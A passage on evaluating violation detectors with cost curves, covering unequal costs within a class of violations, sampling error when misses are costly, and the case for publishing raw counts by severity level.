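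Costs can also vary within a class. Suppose 49 of the 50 violations cost 10 each if missed, and the last, a credible threat of violence, costs 2,010. The average is 50, so a detector that misses ten violations and raises 95 false alarms appears to have a normalised cost of 0.63. Its true normalised cost is 0.21 if it catches the threat and 2.31 if it misses it. The average works only if the detector is equally likely to miss low-cost and high-cost violations. An evaluator who can sort violations by severity should report recall for each level and collect more examples of the most serious kind, since one example is too few to estimate recall.

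In medicine, how much a miss or a false alarm matters also varies between people, even for the same disease. Vickers and colleagues contrast a man with young children, who wants to find any dangerous cancer early, with one who dislikes invasive procedures. The two men have different thresholds, so no single point on the curve applies to both.

A high cost for misses also magnifies sampling error. The original detector missed 10 of 50 violations. If the violations were independent, the 95% interval for its normalised cost at a ratio of 50 would run from about 0.33 to 0.92. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the misses, so doubling the number of clean transcripts would hardly narrow the interval. If 45 of the violations came from one campaign, the interval would be wider.

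Vickers and colleagues argue that statistical significance matters little for choosing between options. Someone who has to catch a bus now should take the route that was faster on average, even if the difference is not significant. This argument holds when a person has to choose and switching is free, but it doesn't support the claim that one detector is better than another. It is also less persuasive when adopting a new detector costs money or when a larger test could settle the question before anyone has to decide.

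An evaluator can answer most of these objections by publishing the raw counts next to the cost curve, with separate counts for each level of severity, both by case and by row. From 40 hits, 10 misses, 95 false alarms and 855 correct rejections, readers can calculate the cost under their own assumptions. They can also adjust it to their own base rate, provided the error rates within each class stay the same. If a system produces probabilities, the evaluator has to publish the counts at several thresholds, because the best threshold changes with the cost ratio.
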